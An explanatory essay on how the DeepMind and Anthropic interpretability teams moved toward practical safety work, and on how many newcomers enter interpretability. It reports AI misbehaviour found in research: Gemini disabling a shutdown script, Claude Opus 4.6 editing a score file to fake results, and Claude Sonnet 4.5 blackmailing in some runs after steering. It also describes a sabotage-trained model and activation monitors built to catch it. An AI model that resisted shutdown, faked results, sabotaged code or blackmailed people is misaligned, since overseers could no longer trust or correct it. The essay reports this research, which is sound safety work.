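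Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in them. The team still recommended them for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test was weaker evidence about autoencoders than the team implied. If what people label "harmful intent" is a loose mixture of a hundred concepts, a probe restricted to 20 of them would do badly even if the dictionary were perfect and contained all hundred. Marks concluded that the result counted against interpretability in general, at least for this task, since a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might not correspond to a few simple concepts.

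Marks was right about what the experiment could show by itself, but the decision didn't rest on it alone. The team replied that several other practical tests had failed, that autoencoders had many known faults, and that good uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. Marks's alternative reading also wouldn't reassure someone choosing a career in interpretability, because it would make much of the field disappointing, not just one method.

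### A vacancy for a team of two

The team was already acting on these results when it advertised for researchers and engineers in 2025. Google DeepMind mentioned in the advertisement that it had recently given autoencoders a lower priority. The team lists the advertisement before the negative results in its list of posts, so applicants apparently learned of the decision before other researchers saw the evidence.

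The new group, Applied Interpretability, would initially consist of Conmy and the person he hired. It aimed to make methods that use a model's internals a standard way of keeping commercial language models safe. One likely project was building probes to monitor Gemini for signs of use in cyberattacks. Conmy had already put similar safeguards into a production model, solving many of the engineering problems that would come up in the next project.

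In a recruitment advertisement, Google DeepMind's team cited Stephen Casper's argument that researchers should test interpretability tools on real problems. Less than a year and a half earlier, in 2024, Casper had criticised Anthropic for not showing that its features were useful. The team promised to compare every technique with simple alternatives. If a method couldn't beat a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the team would report the failure and work on something else.

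The team was unusually frank about the job's disadvantages. The new recruit would have much less autonomy than a typical PhD student. Conmy would run the group day to day. He would set its direction with Nanda and Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety, and would usually make the final decision. The recruit would spend about half the time on new research and half on putting existing methods into practice, sometimes to meet a short-term need. Some of the work would be tedious, and some would involve details of Gemini that nobody could publish. The team said the job probably wouldn't suit people who valued autonomy and had unusual ideas about what to study.

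Google DeepMind wanted someone who was motivated by impact and broadly agreed with the three leaders about what mattered. In return, the two-person group gave its new member a lot of influence over strategy, and the team promised to choose projects for their value to AGI safety and not for commercial reasons. Anthropic's advertisements for interpretability scientists didn't ask for a commitment to safety, so someone who was only curious about neural networks would have fitted Anthropic's description better than Google DeepMind's.

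The team conceded that some of this work might not be interpretability, because a probe can detect harmful intent without helping anyone understand it. The team cared more about whether a method was useful than whether it met a strict definition of interpretability.

### The case for "pragmatic" interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, extended this approach from one small group to the whole team and urged other researchers to adopt it. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal. It was disappointed with progress, including its own, and thought most existing methods struggled with the long reasoning and complicated tasks of new models. Those models had also begun to do things worth investigating, such as noticing when they were being tested.

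Under the new approach, a researcher starts with a goal that would help AGI go well, such as ensuring that future models behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher substitutes a measurable task on a current one, which the team calls a proxy task. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and develops a new one only if they fail. Researchers may also pursue projects out of curiosity, but only for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, after which they should look for a task that tests whether the discovery is real.

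The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering.

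In another example from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda found this worrying at first. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and saw that the model seemed confused, because it had also been told to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers never needed to look at its activations, because Gemini always complied when they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority.

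That result is good for safety but awkward for a team hired to study the inside of models. The team accepted that its proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability and said it didn't much mind what the work was called. It argued that interpretability researchers' habits, such as considering several explanations and trying to disprove them, would help with other safety problems. It still considered complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some people.

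### What a short deadline might rule out

The obvious danger is that researchers will study whatever soon improves a number. The blogger yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability work can be judged by understanding or by results, and that the second standard tends to replace the first. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than methods that don't. If researchers judge both only by whether they improve a safety measure, they will usually choose the easier ones, and the interpretability projects that survive will be those that beat a benchmark, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

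One critic argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful, and probably wouldn't have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. He feared that a generation of safety researchers would give up on fundamental science without trying it. He later added that he was thinking more of other parts of the field than of Nanda's team.

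Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the dangers of AI. The team had also anticipated part of the objection. A proxy task can test understanding directly. For instance, researchers can look for a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. Even in a project with no immediate use, researchers can make a prediction and check it.

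This answers the claim that the approach has no place for understanding, but it doesn't address the time limit. The team's own post describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" personality is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Google DeepMind's team accepted that the project might have gone nowhere if they had begun with a proxy task. It thought Lindsey's group could reasonably explore because the group had early access to new models and excellent judgement about what to pursue, advantages that most readers lack.

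So the team gave newcomers stricter advice than it thought an experienced group at a leading lab needed. That may be sensible, since a beginner can easily lose months on a project that produces nothing. But newcomers who follow the advice will get less practice at the open-ended research that produced *Zoom In* and the idea of superposition. Access to new models will also matter even more to anyone who wants to do that kind of research.

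### What Nanda told applicants

Nanda's trainees heard about the change before the December post. In August 2025 he told applicants that his interests had shifted and that he was now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. He preferred projects that studied a model's broad behaviour or used interpretability for something practical. He called autoencoders, which his team had made its main project 16 months earlier, a useful tool, but said people could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do.

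Some of the difference in tone between the two statements may come from their intended readers. The team wrote its April 2024 update mostly for other interpretability researchers, while the later call was for people deciding whether to apply. But the priorities did change. By May 2026, Nanda's profile on MATS's website dated his growing pessimism to the middle of 2024 and invited applicants to use whatever tool suited the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning.

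Someone who saw Golden Gate Claude in May 2024 and spent the next year learning to train autoencoders would therefore have found that Nanda, one of the field's best-known mentors, no longer wanted much of that work. His application task would still have given them a chance, because he accepted any problem that showed strong research skill.

The work changed more than the name of the subject. In the August 2025 call, Nanda still offered to help people write a "mech interp paper", and MATS still listed him under interpretability the following May. A trainee who never looks at a model's activations can now count as a newcomer to interpretability, so growth in the number of newcomers no longer shows that more people are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks.

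In spring 2026, Anthropic was still telling applicants that mechanistic understanding was the most robust way to make advanced AI safe. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had by then stopped pursuing that understanding as its main project.

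## Anthropic's later public results, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic announced a similar change of direction on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after Google DeepMind did. In the previous 20 months, it had publicised a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and another for reading words that a model uses in its computation but doesn't write. Dario Amodei had also published his essay urging scientists to take up interpretability while there was still time.

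### Tracing a single answer

The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 listed concepts but didn't show how one concept leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* described a method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studied the mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model.

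A path from neuron to neuron means little if each neuron mixes several concepts. One solution is a replacement model, which swaps the original parts for more readable ones. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains the general idea using GPT-2. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. Both express their results as a sum of a few features. If the transcoder's predictions are good enough, a researcher can replace the neurons with it and run the model on the same text. Attention needs its own transcoders because it moves information between tokens.

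Once a model's parts are described as features, much of the work of tracing how it reached an answer is multiplication. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "virtual weight" for the direct effect of one feature on another. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. If everything else in the prompt contributes 0.5, "Dallas" supplies 2 of the 2.5 units that activate "Texas", or 80 per cent. Repeating this calculation backwards from the answer gives a diagram of the main contributions.

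Amodei describes what happens inside the model when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The team's 2024 experiment with a prompt about Kobe Bryant had found similar intermediate concepts by switching features off one at a time, and tracing added the connections between such concepts.

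The rhyming example was more surprising. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude planned the rhyme in advance, although a language model produces one token at a time and could wait until the last word to look for one. They also found that Claude used the same concepts in different languages. A diagram that Willison reproduced on his blog shows it working out the opposite of "small" in English, Chinese and French.

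A trace through a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, which might reach the same answer in a different way. Virtual weights can also mislead. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of them connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these connections were side effects of superposition but had no further evidence. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues were still working on the question in a one-layer model. Anthropic's researchers had also found their circuits by hand. Amodei wrote that they had found only a small number and that he expected a model to contain millions.

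Anthropic wrote a post for the general public called *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Willison described it to his readers as the follow-up to the "delightful" Golden Gate Claude, and was pleased that both papers were web pages with interactive diagrams. That October the team published a lighter result about pictures drawn in text characters or in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. In drawings of faces, a feature for eyes was active on the eyes in both formats, and turning down a "smile" feature made the model draw a frown. The researchers also examined a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, which Willison had made popular as a test of new models.

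### A race against the models

Amodei's essay appeared in April 2025, a month after the circuit papers. He argues that several dangers arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and talking to the model is a poor way to find out, which Amodei compares to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. He thinks the same ignorance has polarised the debate. Without solid evidence of a model scheming in the real world, people have only theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable.

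He also applies the argument to misuse and business. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could see inside a model well enough, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Some companies can't use the models for mortgage assessments because the law requires an explanation of each decision.

His evidence that the problem is solvable comes partly from the circuit papers and partly from an exercise at Anthropic. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the blue teams knew there was something to find, and he doesn't say how much worse they would have done without the tools.

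Amodei considered interpretability urgent because powerful AI could arrive years before anyone can inspect it properly. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be so ignorant about systems that powerful.

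Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, several years earlier than his forecast for a full diagnosis. Detecting most problems may be an easier standard, but he doesn't explain how the company would meet it so soon when, by his own account, the team had found only a small fraction of a model's concepts.

He asks governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, though he opposes forcing them to use it while the methods are so undeveloped. He also wants governments to restrict chip exports to China, so that democracies have a lead of a year or two that they can use to work on safety. He urges rival companies to put more money into interpretability, and warns them that Anthropic will try to turn it into a commercial advantage.

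The third group is researchers. Amodei tells them that interpretability gets less attention than constant model releases but is arguably more important. He adds, for neuroscientists, that data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains, and that some of the findings may also apply to brains. Someone could therefore accept the appeal out of scientific interest alone, without being worried about AI.

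Amodei argues in the essay that the world needs more interpretability research, but he doesn't show that one more person would do more good there than in another area of safety work. That July, Neel Nanda, who knew the applicants better, said that interpretability already attracted too large a share of them.

### Reading words that never appear

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a very long paper, mainly about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers had developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They wanted to know which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if the numbers at some point inside the model changed slightly. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts:

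$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those at the last layer on the same token or a later one. To read a set of activations $h_\ell$, they computed

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

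Multiplying by $J_\ell$ converts the activations into the effect they would have, on average, at the end of the model. The norm step rescales the converted activations, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

A pattern might make a word likely in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, so averaging over a thousand prompts helps pick out the words the pattern tends to produce in general. An older method, the logit lens, skips the conversion by $J_\ell$. It works nearly as well in the last few layers but gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

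Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. The words in it often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that "ERROR" appeared while Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, and that "injection" and "fake" appeared while it read search results designed to manipulate it.

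Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

To make the swap, they measured how strongly each of the two words was present, $c$, and exchanged the two strengths:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

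where $V$ holds the directions for the two words and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Suppose a model has three activations, with "spider" along the first, "ant" along the second and something unrelated along the third. If $h = (5, 1, 3)$, then $c = (5, 1)$ and $\sigma(c) = (1, 5)$. The difference is $(-4, 4)$, so the new activations are $(1, 5, 3)$. Only the balance between the two animals has changed.

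The basic swap is better evidence about a model's ordinary operation than Golden Gate Claude was, because it uses activation strengths already present in the model, while the clamp in the 2024 paper went far outside the normal range. Replacing "spider" changed the number of legs in the answer, which shouldn't have happened if "spider" had been only a by-product of that answer. The same method supported the earlier claim about rhymes. The planned word appeared in the J-space at the start of a line, and when the researchers swapped it for another, Claude wrote a different line.

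One swap could also change several kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and yuan as the currency. All four computations must therefore have read the country from the same place.

The researchers built the lens to find patterns that affect what a model says, so it isn't surprising that Claude can report what is in the J-space. They acknowledged this and designed a stricter test. They split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside it. They repeated an experiment in which Claude silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it.

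| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached Claude's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The researchers had scaled the changes to the same size, so the small part inside the J-space had far more influence on the answer than the rest. The 5 per cent fell to zero when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

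### What Claude could do without it

In another experiment, the researchers removed the most active J-space contents at every point in a text. According to Anthropic, Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. It was also worse at summarising and writing rhyming verse than a much smaller, unaltered model.

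In a narrower test, the researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing good Spanish. So the model also had information about the language outside the J-space, and the J-space mattered only when Claude had to name the language or reason about it.

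Claude's control over its J-space was imperfect. When told to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, Claude copied the sentence, and "orange" appeared in the readout. A concept Claude was told not to think about appeared in its J-space less than one it was told to think about, but much more than one nobody had mentioned.

The safety experiments produced the most worrying result. Researchers tried to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail by having it act as an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. It never made a threat, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers removed such words from the J-space, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier steering experiment on the same model.

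The lens also detected misconduct in less contrived settings. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where the code looked unremarkable. This second case better demonstrates the lens's value, because reviewers could have discovered the edited file without it, although the researchers already knew that the sabotage model's goals were bad.

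They also tried to change what appeared in the J-space. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, not on the task itself. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that the model's rate of fabricated answers fell from 0.25 to 0.07 and its rate of deception from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space during the tasks, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed them. The words in a model's J-space therefore seem to affect how it behaves, as well as what it reports.

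### A mind, a workspace or a list of words

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of how some information in the brain becomes conscious. The theory says that many specialised systems work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small shared channel that all of them can read. The J-space resembles such a channel in several ways. It holds few concepts, and in some parts of the network its patterns connect to about a hundred times as many components as ordinary patterns do.

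Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which a thought is available for report and reasoning, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is an experience. The researchers claimed evidence only for functions associated with access consciousness. They took no position in the paper on how access relates to experience, and Anthropic said in its public summary that the experiments didn't show that Claude can feel anything.

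Anthropic's promotional language was much looser. The company told readers that a word in the J-space is on the model's mind. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), it described Claude silently reasoning "in its head". Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper but noted that Anthropic did not go as far as claiming its models were conscious. In *Mind the J-Space*, Ojha thought Anthropic had "mostly" been careful, but predicted headlines about a conscious Claude anyway.

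The coverage was more careful than that. The Decoder answered "Not much, really" to the question of what the result meant for the consciousness debate. But its article wrongly presented the Spanish experiment as an effect of suppressing the J-space and wrongly said that Claude had attributed the passage to Victor Hugo. The researchers had swapped one word, and Claude had named Hugo as a famous author in the language.

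"Inner monologue" is also an exaggeration, because at each point in the text the lens gives a ranked list of words, with no grammar to show how they are related. The researchers warned that the lens can represent only concepts that correspond to a single token, though they were working on extending it to phrases. This limitation should also make readers cautious about Anthropic's statement that Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words, since a tool that searches for words will mostly find words.

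Mint opened its report with an example in which researchers asked Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply". Claude wrote only the numbers, but "thoughts" and "consciousness" appeared in the readout. Because the prompt had asked for introspection, this is evidence that Claude can follow an instruction without writing anything about it. It doesn't suggest that Claude was spontaneously reflecting on its own nature.

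Anthropic published commentaries by outside experts alongside the paper. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They thought the J-space met one of their two requirements for a conscious machine, the ability to select information and use it flexibly. The Decoder reports that they also saw early signs of the other, self-monitoring. They helped to develop global workspace theory, so a workspace that appears without anybody designing it favors their own ideas. The researchers pointed out that other scientists explain conscious access differently.

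Even so, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache had serious reservations. In the human brain, loops between the cortex and the thalamus sustain the workspace, but a transformer passes information in only one direction. Claude therefore lacks patterns of spontaneous activity that break down in people who are asleep or under anaesthesia. It also has no body to signal pleasure or pain, and no memory of events that changes during a conversation. They found it hard to imagine a coherent sense of self without these.

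In response to the point about loops, Anthropic agreed that Claude's workspace operates within a single pass through the network, but said that the layers play the part that time plays in the brain, and that attention lets Claude look back at anything earlier in the text. It suggested that loops may not be strictly necessary for the functions of conscious access. This is a reasonable defence of the paper's claims. The objections about the body and memory concern experience, about which Anthropic had made no claim.

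Neel Nanda also wrote a commentary and independently replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. Anthropic chose the commentators, but Nanda leads a competitor's team, and his partial replication is still decent evidence that the basic results are real and not peculiar to Claude. Anthropic also released code and an online demo in which readers could look for hidden words in openly available models.

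### The December 2026 update

By then Anthropic was already presenting the team's work differently. Anthropic wrote on its research page that its early work had mapped the internal mechanisms of models and that it now increasingly applied its methods to real models. Its featured projects included the J-space and natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its activations into readable text.

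Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those worked together. Over the previous year it had moved substantially towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

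One reason was that a model's answers and written reasoning might soon reveal less. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their computation without writing it out, developers will need monitors that read activations directly. This is a stronger argument for interpretability than Amodei could make in 2025 because it is based on measured changes in particular models.

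Another reason was that models had caused real trouble. Lindsey mentioned cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was computing when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. The team had recently put a lot of effort into such cases. In April 2025 Amodei had written that there was no solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking. By December 2026 the interpretability team's job included explaining incidents that had already happened.

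The team planned to monitor models for misaligned intentions that they don't put into words, find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and continue basic research on how models think and generalise from training. The J-lens suits the monitoring work, since "secretly" in a coding model's readout is the sort of warning a monitor might look for. But a monitor in daily use has to be right about models whose goals nobody knows, and the most dramatic successes so far came from models and scenarios that researchers had set up.

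The update came while Anthropic was moving people into safety work more generally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The interpretability team's new priorities therefore fitted the company's wider needs, and don't necessarily mean that its researchers had lost confidence in reaching full understanding.

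Some people outside the company had become more hopeful about that goal. In October Nick Cammarata, second author on *Zoom In* and by now at Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of one open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of what he called neuron poles had one main job. Two OpenAI employees called the work potentially historic. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi thought it was a solid contribution that enthusiasts had overstated. He noted that interpretability researchers were much calmer about it than outsiders. At Anthropic, too, Turner and colleagues had described reading a network like a computer program as an "ambitious hope" as recently as that August.

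The work described in the update is still far from the brain scan that Amodei had publicly imagined, which would find a wide range of problems in one examination. Lindsey described investigations of particular failures and monitors for particular kinds of misconduct. This is closer to the safety audits with real deadlines in Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement for engineers than to what was described in the essay used to invite neuroscientists into the field a year earlier.

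Public communication remained part of the team's work, but its subject had changed since 2024, when the team showed the public a harmless fault it had put into Claude on purpose. Lindsey listed clear public explanations of misalignment among the things the team now had to provide, and gave as examples its posts on recent cybersecurity incidents, in which faults had led Claude to attack real systems.

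## Whether newcomers followed, and why

Interpretability was already a favourite subject among beginners before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and well before Golden Gate Claude. The best early figures come from Charbel-Raphaël, who taught courses on AI safety. In August 2023 he published a long attack on the usual reasons for doing interpretability and argued that too many junior researchers were choosing it.

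### Before the demonstrations

Charbel-Raphaël cited ARENA, an advanced training course in AI safety, where 14 of the 16 final research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. This was only one class, and students often choose projects that use what they have just learned. The figure also doesn't show how many of them went on to do research.

His second figure came from Esben Kran of Apart Research, which runs hackathons (short events where people try out research ideas together). Apart's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other technical subjects, such as safety benchmarks. Charbel-Raphaël gave the ratio without the underlying numbers, so one unusually popular event could have produced much of the difference. Hackathons also require little commitment, so attendance is a better measure of curiosity than of career plans.

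He also wrote that the interpretability streams at MATS, each led by one or more mentors, were among the most competitive. His only source was a tweet. He added that the students at three recent ML4Good bootcamps had all been drawn to interpretability at first. He admitted that he had steered too many people towards it himself, so he probably caused some of the enthusiasm he observed.

Figures from MATS that same summer were less lopsided. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. MATS trainees work with a mentor, so their projects depend partly on which mentors the programme has. ARENA's students may have had a freer choice, or may have been at an earlier stage.

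All of these figures predate the dictionary-learning papers, so those papers can't explain them, but earlier publicity might. OpenAI had published its neuron explanations only a month before the ARENA projects, Chris Olah had been writing for a wide audience for years, and one participant in a later online discussion thought Distill had given interpretability much of its initial boost. Nobody seems to have tested whether earlier publicity explains the figures.

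### MATS applications since 2023

Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in the discussion of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 44 per cent of trainees' research that winter was on interpretability, 18 per cent on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17 per cent on oversight and control. Interpretability's share had been one-fifth the previous summer, so it appears to have surged after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

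Much of the apparent surge may come from how MATS counted and whom it hired as mentors. The summer figure covers final projects in mechanistic interpretability, while the winter figure covers all interpretability research. Neel Nanda had ten trainees that winter, far more than most mentors. One commenter counted about 8 interpretability mentors out of 23 (35 per cent), so interpretability made up a larger share of the research than of the mentors.

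In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS announced a shift away from "such a large interpretability dominance". For summer 2024, it planned to reduce interpretability's share to 35 per cent and raise that of oversight and control to 27 per cent. A smaller share of trainees in interpretability that summer would therefore have reflected MATS's plans, whatever newcomers preferred.

The research areas applicants asked for are better evidence. Kidd reported that interpretability attracted more interest than any other area among 1,331 people who had applied for summer 2024 or the following winter. The retrospective appeared in May 2024, when selection for the summer must have been nearly complete, so most of these people had probably applied before Golden Gate Claude was released. They could have read *Towards Monosemanticity*, but interpretability was already popular before that paper.

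*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned MATS analysis as *MATS fellow selection*, gives total applications for the next five rounds but dates only the last one. The other dates below are estimates based on an assumed two rounds a year.

| Round | Probable date | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
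| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

If those dates are right, applications fell by 26 per cent in the first round after Golden Gate Claude. This makes an immediate rush of new applicants unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Students may find a summer programme easier to attend, so it is fairer to compare only summer rounds. Summer applications rose by 23 per cent in 2025 and by another 52 per cent in 2026. But the totals cover every area of AI safety, and public interest in AI was growing for many other reasons. MATS also reorganised its application process in 2026, which may have affected the number of people who completed it.

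The only later count by research area is from summer 2026. Applicants who passed the first two stages of selection could apply to several mentors, who then ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives these figures for the three largest groups:

| Research area | Streams | People who applied to at least one | Share ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 6.8% |
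| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 9.4% |

According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 1,059 people reached this stage, so about 57 per cent of them applied to an interpretability stream. Many also applied to other areas. Interpretability had fewer applicants than either of the other groups, but it also had fewer streams, and the figures exclude Nanda's stream. It was still the hardest of the three to get into, which agrees with what Charbel-Raphaël had written about MATS three years earlier.

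None of these figures isolates the effect of a public result, and MATS doesn't appear to have published comparable counts by research area from before and after such a result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published the number of applications to their interpretability teams either. In the closest thing to a survey of newcomers' motives, MATS alumni reported how the programme had helped them, not why they chose their subject.

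### Rival explanations

In October 2024 the AI safety writer plex argued that interpretability was coming to dominate alignment because it suited the labs commercially. A company that can see inside its models can find inefficiencies and build better products. plex compared this to the space race, which at its peak took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so the scientists' idealistic work also served a military purpose.

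Newcomers could be affected by this without knowing about it. plex thought people copy those who seem to be doing well, and that interpretability researchers had money, confidence and a growing number of colleagues. Researchers in the older, more philosophical tradition of alignment were more likely to say that the problem was hard and that they didn't know what they were doing.

Other people in the discussion proposed different reasons for the field's popularity. Each reason implies something that could be checked.

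| Explanation | Why newcomers would choose interpretability | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The people doing it look successful | Newcomers change subject when prominent researchers do |
| Career capital | It teaches skills that other AI employers pay for | Many recruits later take ordinary machine learning jobs |
| Tractable projects | A beginner can get a clear result quickly | Other areas with quick results are popular too |
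| Easy access for academics | It resembles ordinary science | Many recruits come from other sciences, with little earlier interest in AI risk |

These explanations can all apply to the same person. A physicist might pick a project because it looks manageable, notice that it would also help them get a job, and be encouraged that a famous researcher works on the same thing.

### Quick results and familiar science

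One participant in the discussion said that interpretability is popular because researchers can make progress on well-defined projects and soon find out whether an idea works. The same person found most other research that might help align very advanced AI "utterly soul grinding", but often argued that the field should do more of it. Critics call choosing work because it is tractable the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because he can see there.

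Nanda's advice to beginners fits this explanation. As of September 2025, he recommended spending no more than a month on the basics, then doing practice projects of one to five days before trying longer ones. He also said people could learn the subject on their own with modest computing power. A student can therefore find out within a few weeks whether they like the work.

Evaluations can also produce quick results, and they have been popular at MATS, where they made up a third of the projects in summer 2023 and drew the most applicants of any group in 2026. But quick results can't be the whole explanation, because Apart's interpretability events drew about three times the average attendance of its other events, even though its safety benchmark hackathons offered similarly short projects. Nanda's view that the puzzles themselves appeal to a certain kind of person would help explain the difference.

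Another commenter, who had talked to a fair number of people entering the field, said these newcomers found interpretability easier to understand than most alignment research and less strange to explain to an academic colleague. plex agreed that this was a large part of the answer, and was open to it being the main cause, together with career capital.

Some recruits' histories support the point about academics. Anthropic's team had hired people from physics, neuroscience and astronomy by July 2023. Charbel-Raphaël said he began by looking for a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning. He took up interpretability without asking much about whether it would help.

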